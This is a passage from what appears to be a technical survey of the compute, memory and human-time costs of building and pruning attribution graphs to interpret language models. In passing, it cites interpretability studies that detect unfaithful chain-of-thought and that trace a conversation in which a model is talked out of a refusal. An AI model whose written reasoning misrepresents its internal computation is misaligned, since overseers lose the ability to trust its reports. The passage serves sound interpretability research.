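Yang and colleagues give enough detail for a better one. A graph for a simple question about an image took them 20 minutes on one H100. Each image becomes 256 tokens, so with a short question the prompt has about 280. They traced at most 7,500 features. The formula gives

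$$2 \times 4 \times 10^{9} \times 280 \times 7{,}500 \approx 1.7 \times 10^{16} \text{ FLOPs}$$

or 34 seconds at half of peak speed. The measured time is 35 times as long, even though the formula probably overstates the arithmetic.

They don't explain where the time went, but the number of sources may be one reason. About 450,000 features are active on such a prompt, and each of the 7,500 targets can have edges from a large share of them. The program has to load the decoder vectors of all these sources, store the edges and repeatedly rank the features to decide which to trace next. Circuit-tracer also keeps decoders on disk by default, which saves GPU memory but can be slow. Tracing all 450,000 features at the same speed would have taken about 20 hours.

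To make one graph readable, Yang and colleagues spent about 20 H100-hours collecting the examples needed to label its roughly 1,000 features, 60 times as long as computing the graph itself took. Teams that use a transcoder with existing labels, such as those on Neuronpedia, avoid this step.

*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) reports 14 to 24 minutes per prompt on an L4, a much slower Nvidia chip. That time includes measuring features on extra prompts and grouping those features, so computing the graph alone must have taken less.

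Image generators usually process thousands of image patches at once, so each pass takes a lot of compute, and even a graph with few targets takes a long time. *DifFRACT* (2026) applied the method to two of these models with a limit of 1,000 nodes per graph. On an A100, an older Nvidia chip, a graph took 46 minutes on average for FLUX.1[dev] and 23 minutes for the smaller SD3.5-medium, or at least 2.8 and 1.4 seconds per node.

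For planning, a time measured on a team's own system is safer than the formula, which is more useful for predicting how that time will change. If the graph of a 50-token prompt takes ten seconds and the program traces every active feature, the graph of a 500-token prompt will probably take around 100 times as long.

### Tracing attention as well

An ordinary attribution graph doesn't explain why attention went to a particular token, as in the "Aunt Sally" example. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, say that this makes the graph useless for many prompts. Their extension explains the attention with two further calculations.

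The first explains an attention head's scores. When a head decides how much the current token should draw on an earlier one, it compares a query, computed from the current token's stream, with a key, computed from the earlier token's stream. The score is

$$\text{score} = x_q^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_k$$

where $x_q$ and $x_k$ are the two streams and $W_{QK}$ is a fixed matrix for that head. Kamath and colleagues write each stream as a sum of active features, a constant and an error. Multiplying out the product gives one term for every pair of components. For a query feature $i$ and a key feature $j$, with activities $a_i$ and $a_j$ and feature vectors $v_i$ and $v_j$, the term is

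$$a_i\, a_j\, v_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, v_j$$

The largest terms show which pairs of features made the head attend where it did. At the second "Aunt" in the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the heads that copied "Sally" attended to features for names in general and for names of aunts and uncles. When Kamath and colleagues removed the aunt-or-uncle features from those heads' input at the "Sally" token, Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and suggested other aunts' names.

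Each of these terms takes little arithmetic, but there are many of them. Suppose 100 features are active per token in each layer of a model shaped like Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers with 8 heads each. A 20-token prompt has about 440 million terms, and a 1,000-token prompt has about a trillion. An H100 at half its peak speed could compute the trillion terms in just over a second, but storing them at 2 bytes each would take 2 TB. It makes more sense to compute them only for the heads and tokens that matter to the graph.

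The second calculation, finding those heads, is harder. An edge between two transcoder features can pass through a different head at each layer. With 8 heads, each layer offers nine choices, including staying in the stream, so features ten layers apart have $9^{10}$, or about 3.5 billion, possible sequences, not counting the different tokens a route could visit. A backward pass gives the sum over all these routes with little compute, but it doesn't give each route's contribution. CLTs have the same problem.

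Kamath and colleagues avoid it by making every edge only one layer long. They train sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer and connect only features in neighbouring layers. Each head's contribution to an edge, which they call its head loading, is then

$$a_s\, a_t \left(v_t^{\top} O_h V_h\, v_s\right) \text{attention}_h(p_s, p_t)$$

Here $v_s$ and $v_t$ are the source's and target's feature vectors, $V_h$ and $O_h$ are the head's fixed matrices for reading and writing information, and the last factor is the head's attention weight from the target's token to the source's token.

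This changes the compute needed for both training and attribution. The autoencoders replace the CLT, and training them takes only as much compute as training a set of PLTs with the same number of features. For Gemma 2 2B, that is about a seventh of the compute needed to train the CLT.

In an autoencoder graph, each backward pass covers only one layer, but there are more features to trace because every layer has its own dictionary. With 100 active features in each of 26 layers, a prompt has 2,600 targets per token, and each pass takes about a twenty-sixth of $2PT$. The total is $2P \times 100 \times T^2$, which is 43% of the simple formula's result for a CLT with 235 active features. However, these passes have to go through the MLPs, which CLT passes skip. For short prompts, a well-written program would therefore need about six times as much arithmetic for the autoencoder graph as for the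 CLT graph.

The main drawback, as usual with autoencoders, is that effects passing through an MLP are no longer linear, so an edge may hold only for the exact prompt. Kamath and colleagues also tried two designs that keep the transcoders and replace or describe the attention layers. In both, errors built up from layer to layer, and error nodes dominated the graphs.

Even with autoencoders, the method explains a head's scores but does not fully explain how the tokens' relative scores determine where the head attends. A head may attend to one token because another scored low, and researchers still have to look for such cases by hand.

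In August 2025, Lindsey and colleagues noted that nobody had yet reproduced attention tracing on open models. Since then, Neuronpedia has launched a version by the research group OpenMOSS, which combines attention-score tracing with Lorsa, a sparse replacement for attention layers. Lorsa is another trained network, so it adds to the compute needed for training.

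## Pruning graphs and handling long prompts

Raw attribution graphs are too large to read for almost any prompt, and too large to store for longer ones. Programs usually store the edges in a table with a row for each target and a column for each source, so the table grows with the square of the number of active features. The figures below assume 235 active features per token and 4 bytes per entry. Error nodes and input tokens would add about a tenth.

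| Prompt length | Active features | Table of edges |
|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens | 4,700 | 88 MB |
| 64 tokens | 15,000 | 0.9 GB |
| 1,000 tokens | 235,000 | 220 GB |
| 100,000 tokens | 23.5 million | 2.2 PB |

At this rate, the table for a 600-token prompt would fill the memory of an H100. Only about a quarter of the entries can be non-zero, and storing just those would reduce the 1,000-token table to about 55 GB. The table would still grow with the square of the prompt length, as the compute does.

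Graphs become unreadable much earlier. Ameisen and colleagues report that even short prompts can produce graphs with millions of edges, so they prune every graph to the nodes and edges that matter most for the output.

### The pruning algorithm

A made-up graph with five nodes shows how pruning works. The input token "Dallas" activates a Texas feature and a general feature for place names. Both affect a "say Austin" feature, which raises the score of the output "Austin". "Dallas" also has a weak direct edge to the output.

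| Edge | Weight | Share of the target's input |
|---|---|---|
| Dallas → Texas | 6 | 1 |
| Dallas → place names | 3 | 1 |
| Texas → say Austin | 8 | 0.8 |
| Place names → say Austin | −2 | 0.2 |
| Say Austin → output | 19 | 0.95 |
| Dallas → output | 1 | 0.05 |

The algorithm has five steps:

1. Make every weight positive, so that −2 becomes 2.
2. Divide each weight by the total for its target, so that every node's inputs add up to 1. This gives the last column of the table.
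3. Compute each node's influence on the output by multiplying the shares along every path and adding up the paths. "Say Austin" has an influence of 0.95, Texas has 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76, and place names have 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.19. All paths start at "Dallas", so its influence is 0.76 + 0.19 + 0.05 = 1.
4. Rank the nodes by influence and keep the smallest set that reaches 80% of the total. The total is 2.90. "Dallas", "say Austin" and Texas together have 2.71, or 93%, while the first two alone have only 67%. The algorithm therefore keeps these three, along with the output, and removes place names.
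5. Repeat steps 2 and 3 on the remaining graph, then score each edge by its share times its target's influence. Keep the highest-scoring edges that reach 98% of the total. The three edges from "Dallas" through Texas and "say Austin" to the output each score 0.95, and the direct edge scores 0.05. The first three make up 98.3% of the total, so the direct edge goes.

When the graph has several possible outputs, the algorithm weights each one by its probability.

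The pruned example shows only the two-step route, although the original graph also had a shortcut. A researcher who cares about minor routes has to set a higher edge threshold.

Ameisen and colleagues describe the 80% threshold as only very roughly the share of influence that pruning preserves. Influence that passes through three nodes counts three times in the total, so the threshold does not mean that the graph explains 80% of the output.

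Taking the absolute values of weights also hides cancellation. If one feature contributes +10 to a target and another contributes −9, they receive shares of 53% and 47%, even though their effects nearly cancel. However, it keeps strongly suppressive features in the graph, whereas signed weights might let them cancel out and disappear.

### Adding up the paths

The third step looks hard because a large graph has an enormous number of paths. Matrix multiplication adds them up without listing them. If $A$ is the table of shares, with a row for each target, then $A^2$ contains the total for all paths of two edges, $A^3$ for all paths of three, and so on. The sum over paths of every length is

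$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix.

This sum always ends because each edge leads to a later layer, so a path can visit at most one feature per layer. In a model with $L$ layers, the longest path runs from an input token through $L$ features to the output. It has $L+1$ edges, so all higher powers of $A$ are zero. In the example, the longest path has three edges, so the sum stops at $A^3$.

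Ameisen and colleagues' pseudocode computes the matrix inverse, which gives the influence of every node on every other node. Pruning only needs the influence on the outputs. A program can get this by starting with a row of output probabilities, multiplying it by $A$ up to $L+1$ times and adding up the results. (The pseudocode multiplies $B$ by a column of probabilities instead. With its own layout of $A$, that would give zero for every node.)

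For a graph with $n$ nodes and a model with $L$ layers, the inverse takes about $2n^3$ FLOPs and repeated multiplication takes at most $2n^2(L+1)$. On a 64-token prompt with 26 layers, the inverse takes $6.8 \times 10^{12}$ FLOPs and repeated multiplication takes at most $1.2 \times 10^{10}$, about 560 times fewer. On a 1,000-token prompt, the inverse would take an H100 about 13 minutes at half its 32-bit peak speed, if the table fitted in memory. Repeated multiplication would take about 8,700 times fewer FLOPs.

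A program can do better still by working backwards through the layers. Once it has processed all the layers after a node, that node's influence is final, so it needs to use each edge only once. It could add up the influence as the backward passes produce the edges, keeping the strongest edges and discarding the rest, without storing the full table. It would still have to run a backward pass for every active feature.

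### How much pruning removes

With their default thresholds, Ameisen and colleagues typically get about 10 times fewer nodes and 500 times fewer edges, though this depends on prompt length. Most of the reduction in edges comes from removing nodes. If edges were spread evenly, keeping a tenth of the nodes would keep a hundredth of the edges, and edge pruning would then have to remove four fifths of the rest. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so researchers then group features by hand.

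The size of a raw graph is a poor predictor of its size after pruning. In *DifFRACT*, the study of image generators, graphs for features that process the text prompt were smaller before pruning than graphs for features that process the image. After pruning, they were larger, with a median of 493 nodes compared with 310.

Ameisen and colleagues chose the 80% and 98% thresholds by hand and call them arbitrary. Other researchers have mostly kept the 80% threshold, but the edge threshold varies. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) uses 95%. Comparisons of graph size mean little without both thresholds, but they are optional fields in the file format in Neuronpedia's *Upload Graph & Feature Details Instructions and Validators*.

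Pruning can also make a graph look more complete than it is. In the example, removing the place-names feature raises Texas's share of the input to "say Austin" from 80% to 100%. Lindsey and colleagues avoid this when scoring pruned graphs by adding each removed feature's output to the error node at the same layer and token, so the replacement score falls as pruning removes more features.

This score is also the basis for their advice to train with 5 to 10 times as many active features as the final graph should have. When they pruned graphs from CLTs of different sparsity to different sizes, combining sparsity from training with pruning did better than relying mostly on either one.

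Following this advice takes a lot of memory, because the table of edges becomes 25 to 100 times as large as for a CLT trained at the final sparsity. On long prompts, a team may have to use a sparser CLT than the one that would give the best pruned graph, or avoid computing the full table.

### Whether influence measures importance

Ameisen and colleagues tested the influence scores on 20 prompts by switching off each feature in turn and measuring how much the model's output probabilities changed. Influence predicted the size of the change best, followed by the weight of the feature's direct edge to the output, then the feature's activity.

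A second test, on 20 prompts, compared one feature's influence on another with the change in the second feature when the first was switched off. The two measures had a rank correlation of 0.72, where 1 would mean they ranked all the pairs identically. Few pairs had a large influence but no measured effect, or the reverse.

Ameisen and colleagues point out that part of this agreement is built in, because experiments with frozen attention use the same fixed weights as the graph and so are nearly certain to confirm direct effects between features. Agreement on indirect effects, which pass through other features, is more informative.

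A feature can have high influence without being specific to the answer. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* reports an attempt to make a model name Facebook's founder when prompted about another company, such as Alibaba, by amplifying 67 features. Amplifying all 67 worked in some runs, but amplifying only the 1, 3, 5 or 10 most influential never worked at any of the four strengths tested. The most influential features mainly promoted generic question answering.

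*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) reports a similar result in Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. After "Someone who handles financial records is", a model should produce "an", because the next word will be "accountant". Features for "accountant" were active before the model had produced either word, and switching such planning features off made "an" less likely. Yet only a small share of the total influence passed through them. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that much of the rest passed through features that promote articles in general, "a" as well as "an".

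If a graph starts from the score for "an" alone, pruning may therefore favour these general features over the ones that decide between "an" and "a". For this question, it is better to start from the difference between the two scores, because anything that promotes both words equally cancels out. The circuit-tracer library supports this without additional backward passes.

### Adaptive graphs

Computing a full graph and then discarding nine tenths of its nodes wastes most of the backward passes. For longer prompts, Ameisen and colleagues build the graph adaptively:

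1. Trace the outputs, which gives a first estimate of every feature's influence.
2. Trace the features with the most influence among those not yet traced.
3. Update the influence estimates using the new edges, and repeat the second step until the graph has a chosen number of traced features.

The table of edges then needs only one row per traced feature. With circuit-tracer's default limit of 7,500 features, a 1,000-token prompt needs about 7 GB instead of 220 GB. The number of backward passes falls from 235,000 to 7,500, which by the simple formula shortens the computation from 41 minutes to about 80 seconds. The number of passes no longer depends on prompt length, so memory and compute grow only linearly with length, at least until the attention work becomes significant.

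An untraced feature can still appear in the graph as a source, but the graph doesn't show what activated it. The algorithm treats the feature like an error node when estimating influence.

The method can also miss important features that work through many weak intermediates. Suppose an early feature affects the output only by activating 100 later features, each responsible for 0.5% of the output's input. If none of the 100 ranks high enough to be traced, the algorithm never finds the edges from the early feature to them. It assigns the early feature no influence, even though up to half of the output might depend on it.

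This risk grows with the length of the prompt. At 235 active features per token, a limit of 7,500 covers every feature in a prompt of up to about 32 tokens, but only 3% of the features at 1,000 tokens. That may be enough if the computation depends on a few tokens, but if it is spread over hundreds, the graph could leave out most of it. To check for this, researchers can double the limit on a few prompts and see whether the main paths change.

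### What current tools can handle

Most researchers who make attribution graphs of open models use circuit-tracer. Hanna and colleagues recommend running it on a GPU with at least 15 GB of memory for Gemma 2 2B and up to 40 GB for larger models. The free GPUs on Google Colab, a service for running code in a browser, meet the smaller requirement.

A CLT is far larger than that. The one the Anthropic Fellows trained for Gemma 2 2B, with 2.5 million features, takes up about 168 GB at 2 bytes per weight. Keeping the decoders on disk works because a graph needs only those of the active features. On a 20-token prompt with 235 active features per token, those decoders take up about 0.3 GB. The encoder for this CLT takes up 11.5 GB and is harder to keep on disk, because the program has to check every feature to find the active ones. Circuit-tracer also has an option to load encoder weights only when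 needed.

Hanna and colleagues say the number of traced features is limited because the edge table grows and attribution slows on long prompts. Users can raise the limit if they have enough memory. *CodeCircuit*, which analyses generated code, allowed up to 8,192 features per graph but skipped prompts longer than 550 characters.

The largest model on circuit-tracer's list is Gemma 3 27B, for which only PLTs are available. According to the documentation of version 0.5.0, the Gemma 3 models need an alternative backend (the software that runs the model), which Hanna and colleagues describe as experimental, slower and less memory-efficient. The 27B model's weights take up 54 GB at 2 bytes each, which leaves about 26 GB free on one H100. The PLTs have 262,000 features in each of the 62 layers, and their encoders alone take up about 175 GB, so the program has to load them in parts. The documentation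 doesn't give a running time or a maximum prompt length for this model.

As of November 2025, circuit-tracer needed the whole language model to fit on one GPU. The program in *ADAG* can split a larger model across several GPUs. It also has no transcoder weights to store, because it uses the model's own neurons.

The limits have been tighter on Neuronpedia, a website that makes graphs in the browser. When it added Qwen3 4B in August 2025, it accepted prompts of at most 64 tokens. Lin (2025) wrote in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* that the limit would rise once the site adopted memory improvements from a newer version of circuit-tracer. Graphs of that length were already hard to display, so the site added a way to stretch and scroll through graphs of more than 16 tokens. Neuronpedia has since added graphs for Gemma 3, but the announcement, *Assistant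 Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* (Chanin, Hanna and colleagues, 2026), gives no token limit.

### Graphs of longer texts

Many of the behaviours researchers most want to explain span whole conversations or long chains of reasoning. In August 2025, Lindsey and colleagues listed graphs of thousands or hundreds of thousands of tokens as an open question. They didn't know whether a few tokens would dominate such graphs or the computation would be spread over many.

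One approach is to merge nodes after tracing. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) studies models that answer questions using retrieved documents. It adds up the effects of all the features at each token, so that the nodes of the final graph are tokens. For a 1,000-token prompt, the table of effects between tokens has a million entries and takes up 4 MB. The result is easy to store and compare, but the program still has to compute the effects between features first, and the final graph shows which tokens mattered but not what the model did with them.

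Another approach is to trace only part of the output. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) examines whether a model's written reasoning matches its internal computation. It traces selected tokens in each sentence of the reasoning and combines the results into one small graph per sentence. This reduces the number of graphs, but tracing a token late in the text still involves the features of all earlier tokens.

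In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) changed the features themselves by training sparse autoencoders to reconstruct the average of the residual stream over all the tokens in a turn, meaning one message from the user or the model. Each turn then has the same number of active features regardless of its length. The motivation, given in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), is that with ordinary features, even a short transcript can have thousands to millions of feature activations to interpret.

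The autoencoders were trained on four layers of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with 128 active features per turn in each layer. A conversation of 10 turns and 250 tokens has about 5,000 possible nodes with per-turn features, compared with 128,000 with per-token features. This shrinks the table of edges from about 66 GB to 0.1 GB. Tracing also takes fewer backward passes, because each one covers a feature's average input over a whole turn.

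Der and colleagues used this to study a 14-turn conversation in which the model first refused a request, then complied, and finally produced repetitive nonsense. Pruning reduced the graph from 7,239 nodes and 10.4 million edges to about 1,300 nodes and 110,000 edges. They traced the nonsense back through a feature for attempts to override safety rules to earlier features for nuclear weapons and safety disclaimers. When they used per-token features, they traced it to features for chemical names and the JSON data format, which did not explain the nonsense.

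That is one hand-picked conversation, and their broader tests are more mixed. In one test, they gave the model a system prompt with 12 paragraphs of instructions and asked eight questions, each related to one paragraph. Compared with a neutral question, each question raised the relevant paragraph's share of the influence, but only by 0.3 to 1.8 percentage points. Per-token features gave nearly the same increases.

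They also changed source features in 300 conversations and compared the effects with the edge weights. The direction of the effect almost always matched, but the size matched less well for turn-averaged features than for per-token ones, and less well in longer conversations. The edges are approximations, as in other autoencoder graphs.

Averaging also discards the details that determine each next word. When Der and colleagues used the turn-averaged autoencoder to reconstruct the streams of individual tokens, the error was larger than if it had predicted zero everywhere. The method suits questions about the character of a whole response, such as why a model gave in to a request, but it can't replace a token-level graph for questions like why the model said "Austin".

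On documents of 24,000 to 32,000 tokens, about 150 times the length of the average training example, the features still identified the main topics more reliably than per-token features did. Der and colleagues did not build attribution graphs for those documents.

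## The total cost of a study with many prompts

The cost of a study is the cost of training the transcoder plus the number of prompts times the cost of each graph:

$$C_{\text{total}} = C_{\text{training}} + n \times C_{\text{graph}}$$

Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a CLT for Gemma 2 2B takes 210 H100-hours. The same amount of compute is enough for about 75,000 full graphs of 64-token prompts, but only about 300 of 1,000-token prompts. Training therefore takes most of the compute in a study of short prompts, while computing the graphs takes most of it in a study with more than a few hundred long prompts.

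### When the graphs cost as much as the training

Each graph takes about $2PkT^2$ FLOPs, where $T$ is the prompt length, so the number of graphs that together use as much compute as training is inversely proportional to $T^2$.

| | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Hypothetical 80-layer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the CLT | 210 H100-hours | 3,844 H100-hours | 57,000 H100-hours |
| One 64-token graph | 10 seconds | 36 seconds | 4 minutes |
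| One 1,000-token graph | 41 minutes | 2.4 hours | 17 hours |
| 64-token graphs that equal the training | 75,000 | 390,000 | 820,000 |
| 1,000-token graphs that equal the training | 300 | 1,600 | 3,400 |

The table assumes dense training, 235 active features per token, and half of peak speed for both training and graphs. It also assumes the program traces every active feature and runs each backward pass through the whole model. The break-even numbers rise with model size mainly because the larger models' CLTs also have more features and train on more tokens.

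Better software can greatly raise or lower these numbers. For Gemma 2 2B, the sparse kernels timed by Zhuo and colleagues would cut training to about 72 H100-hours, so about 100 graphs of 1,000 tokens would use as much compute as training. Skipping the MLPs in the backward passes would raise the number of graphs to about 3,300, and tracing only 7,500 features per graph would raise it to about 9,600.

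Low efficiency also changes this comparison. If training ran at 7.4% of peak speed, as calculated for the Llama run by Draye and colleagues, and graphs took 35 times as long as the formula gives, as they did for Yang and colleagues, training would take as much computing time as about 14,000 graphs of 64 tokens instead of 75,000.

A single team rarely makes that many graphs, but many teams can use the same public transcoder. Visitors to Neuronpedia had made 7,000 graphs by August 2025. If these had all been 64-token graphs of Gemma 2 2B, they would have taken about 20 H100-hours, less than a tenth of the estimate for training one CLT.

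### Cheaper training, more expensive graphs

A set of PLTs with 2 million features takes about 29 H100-hours to train on a billion tokens, which saves 181 hours compared with the CLT. But the program has to trace the active features in every layer. With 26 layers, going from 10 to 100 active features per layer raises the total per token from 260 to 2,600, so every graph takes ten times as many backward passes.

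Both settings are realistic, since McDougall and colleagues trained PLTs for every layer of the Gemma 3 models with targets of 10 and 100 active features. The next table applies these targets to Gemma 2 2B.

| | CLT, 235 active per token | PLTs, 10 per layer | PLTs, 100 per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 210 hours | 29 hours | 29 hours |
| One 64-token graph | 10 seconds | 11 seconds | 112 seconds |
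| One 1,000-token graph | 41 minutes | 46 minutes | 7.6 hours |
| Study with 1,000 prompts of 64 tokens | 213 hours | 32 hours | 60 hours |
| Study with 1,000 prompts of 1,000 tokens | 896 hours | 788 hours | 7,616 hours |

With 100 active features per layer, the PLTs lose their compute advantage after about 6,400 graphs of 64 tokens, or 26 graphs of 1,000 tokens. With 10 per layer, they keep it for about 600,000 of the short graphs or 2,500 of the long ones. Sparser PLTs therefore need the least compute for most studies, but more of the influence in their graphs is likely to come from error nodes.

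The denser PLTs also need more memory. For a 64-token prompt, the table of edges grows from 1.1 GB to 111 GB, more than an H100 can hold. Tracing at most 7,500 features avoids this and makes the number of backward passes the same for all three designs. However, at that length the limit covers half of the CLT's active features and 45% of the sparser PLTs', but less than 5% of the denser PLTs'.

### Why one graph is rarely enough

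An attribution graph explains the choice of one output token, but most answers contain many tokens. Computing a separate full graph for each token of a 100-token answer to a 64-token prompt would take about 56 minutes on Gemma 2 2B. Most of that work would be repeated, because later tokens don't change the features at earlier ones. A program could in principle compute the edges once for the whole text, in just over a minute, and then calculate the influences on each output separately.

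Researchers also have to check a graph by changing features in the original model. Ameisen and colleagues suppress one group of features at a time, try different ranges of layers, and report the range with the largest effect on the output. Choosing the largest effect makes the test easier to pass. Testing ten groups with 26 ranges each takes 260 forward passes, which use less than 2% of the compute needed for a 64-token graph.

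Some questions need a second prompt from the start. The graphs include only active features, so they omit features whose suppression mattered. To find such features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, Ameisen and colleagues compared prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin". "Can't answer" features were active for Batkin, but features for known people suppressed them for Jordan.

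Even a confirmed graph describes only one run of the model, an "execution trace", as Lindsey and colleagues put it. To study addition more generally, Ameisen and colleagues measured the features' activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. These measurements require only forward passes, but few subjects have a set of cases small enough to test in full.

The fixed weights between features don't depend on the prompt. For the CLT on Gemma 2 2B, computing these weights for every pair of features in different layers would take an H100 less than 20 seconds, but storing them would take about 4 TB. The weights are hard to use because two features that are never active together can have a large weight between them, and because the weights leave out all effects that pass through attention.

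Ameisen and colleagues reduced the first problem by giving more weight to pairs that are often active together. In one analysis, they counted joint activity over about 150 million tokens. Collecting such data for Gemma 2 2B would take little more than one H100-hour, so compute does not prevent a general account of the model. Even with this weighting, they found most connections hard to understand outside narrow subjects such as addition.

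Comparing transcoders also takes many graphs. Ameisen and colleagues evaluated theirs on only 260 prompts because the graphs take so much compute. By the formula, 260 graphs of 64 tokens on Gemma 2 2B take just 44 minutes, which is too little to explain the limit. But they needed a separate set of graphs for each size of CLT and PLT they compared, and for neurons. They also scored the graphs before pruning, so they couldn't save compute by tracing only the most influential features.

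### A study with 290,795 graphs

The largest published use of attribution graphs is Meta's *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues, 2026). It tested whether the graphs can reveal mistakes in a model's chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes out before its answer. The researchers expected correct and incorrect steps to produce graphs with different structures, which a program could learn to tell apart without anyone reading the graphs.

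The researchers had the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B solve Boolean expressions, arithmetic expressions and school maths problems from the GSM8K test. A larger Llama model judged whether each step was correct. A program also checked the Boolean and arithmetic steps, and the researchers kept only those on which both agreed. They discarded everything after the first mistake in a solution, because it is unclear whether a valid calculation that uses a wrong number counts as correct.

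For each remaining step, they computed a graph at the step's last token and pruned it to the nodes that together account for 80% of the influence. They summarised the graph with statistics such as the number of active features, their average influence and the density of the connections. They then trained a standard classifier to predict from these statistics whether the step was wrong.

The results are AUROC scores, the chance that the classifier rates a random wrong step as more suspicious than a random correct one. Guessing gives 50%.

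| Task | Steps, with one graph each | Wrong steps | AUROC with graphs | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 126,624 | 0.2% | 75.9% | 58.8% |
| Arithmetic | 155,434 | 1.2% | 92.5% | 76.5% |
| GSM8K | 8,737 | 6.6% | 70.2% | 62.6% |

Graphs did better on all three tasks than the other methods, which used the model's output probabilities or its internal activations. But the classifier is far from a practical error detector. If it were set to catch 95% of the mistakes on GSM8K, it would also flag 80% of the correct steps. The Boolean result is based on only about 50 mistakes in the test set.

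The classifier also transferred poorly between tasks. When Zhao and colleagues trained it on arithmetic and tested it on GSM8K, its AUROC was 57.0%, below the best method without graphs. A new kind of problem would therefore need its own labelled steps and graphs. A classifier trained on all three tasks did about as well on GSM8K as one trained on GSM8K alone.

In two examples, they used the graphs to correct the model. Asked to compute 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), Llama multiplied too early and answered 105. The graph contained a highly active multiplication feature in the last layer, and when they switched it off, the model correctly answered 147. In the other example, they fixed a mistake by strengthening a multiplication feature.

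Zhao and colleagues trained PLTs with 131,072 features per layer on 32 H200s but don't report the training time. Four passes over their 10 billion tokens would take $8.2 \times 10^{21}$ FLOPs by the dense formula, or about 4,600 H100-hours at half of peak speed. The loss mostly stopped improving after about 4,000 steps, so a shorter run might have been enough.

They don't report the time or hardware for the graphs either. If the average text was 200 tokens long, the formula gives 26 seconds per graph and about 2,100 H100-hours for all 290,795. That is nearly half of the training estimate, even with a limit of 4,096 traced features per graph. The PLTs activate that many features on every token (128 in each of 32 layers), so on a 200-token text the program traced at most 0.5% of the active features. Tracing all of them would have taken 200 times as long.

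The paper describes the method as a scientific tool that is orders of magnitude more resource-intensive than the alternatives. Some of that compute may be unnecessary. On arithmetic, removing the statistics on the graph's connections lowered the AUROC only from 92.5% to 90.9%. Removing the statistics on the features' influence and activity lowered it to 88.3%. Measuring influence requires a graph, but measuring activity requires only a forward pass and the encoder. The paper doesn't test a classifier that uses activity alone, which would need much less compute.

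### The time needed to read a graph

When Anthropic announced its results in March 2025, it said that understanding the circuits took "a few hours of human effort", even for prompts of only tens of words. If a few hours means three, reading a 64-token graph of Gemma 2 2B takes about a thousand times as long as computing it. At that rate, one person would need about 20 working weeks to read 260 graphs, and more than 400 working years to read all the graphs in the study by Zhao and colleagues.

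When people read every graph, human time therefore limits a study more than compute does. Each finding takes more time than reading a single graph, because Anthropic's researchers got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Much of the time goes to labelling features and sorting them into groups. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from automatic labels but generally found human ones more reliable. They also tried to group features automatically, by clustering their decoder vectors or their connections, but no method covered all the groupings they needed. Human labels can be wrong too. In the addition study, the researchers first labelled one feature as representing any sum that ends in 5, when it actually represented adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. They found the mistake only because they could check every possible problem.

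Labels and groups from one prompt often can't be reused for the next. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them, because each feature covered only some of the contexts in which the model outputs "during". Features also became more specific as the CLT grew. A larger CLT can therefore give researchers more features to group, in addition to taking more compute to train.

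Stronger pruning leaves fewer nodes to read, but the graph explains less. When Ameisen and colleagues pruned the graph for one acronym prompt, keeping 95% of the influence left 236 nodes and a completeness score of 0.87. The default threshold of 80% left 55 nodes and a score of 0.70, and a threshold of 70% left 27 nodes and a score of 0.58.

*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* tries to replace the manual grouping. A language model lists concepts that might matter, such as Dallas, Texas and capital cities, and writes a short test prompt for each. A program then records which words in these prompts each feature responds to, and uses fixed rules to name and group the features. On five short prompts, the grouped features had an average replacement score of 0.54, compared with 0.70 for the graphs they came from.

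In August 2025, Lindsey and colleagues still listed automating the whole analysis, from grouping features to testing the result with interventions, as an open question. They also suggested measuring how long researchers take to correctly explain a new behaviour with different tools, which would show whether attribution graphs save time overall. Language models have improved much since then, so automatic reading may already work better than these early attempts suggest.

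### What a model update requires

Developers often release several versions of a model, and a graph of one version isn't evidence about another. After an update, researchers have to recompute the graphs and repeat the interventions. They may also have to retrain the transcoder, depending on how much the model has changed.

For the chat versions of Gemma 3, McDougall and colleagues fine-tuned the sparse autoencoders and transcoders they had trained on the base models, which have learned only to continue text, rather than training new ones. They fine-tuned them on conversations in which the users' messages came from public datasets and the Gemma models wrote the replies. They report that training converged faster this way and that the features of the two versions were easier to compare. They did this for every transcoder in the release, including the CLTs.

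They give no figures for the compute saved. If fine-tuning needed a tenth of the original tokens, updating the CLT for Gemma 2 2B would take 21 H100-hours instead of 210, and storing the new activations would take 24 TB instead of 240 TB. Researchers would still have to check whether the old feature labels are still correct, because a feature's meaning can change during fine-tuning.

Zhao and colleagues trained their PLTs on the chat version of Llama with ordinary web text, then tested whether further training on a million conversations improved them. The AUROC rose from 70.2% to 72.0% on GSM8K, fell from 92.5% to 91.4% on arithmetic, and hardly changed on Boolean expressions. This suggests that a team can sometimes skip the extra training. It doesn't show that a transcoder still works after the model itself changes, because both sets of PLTs were trained on the same version of Llama.

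A good first step after an update is to run the old transcoder on the updated model and measure its reconstruction error and replacement scores. This takes far less compute than retraining. Reuse is much less likely to work for a new model trained from scratch. If the new model has a different width, the old encoder and decoder vectors are the wrong length.

### Use on production models

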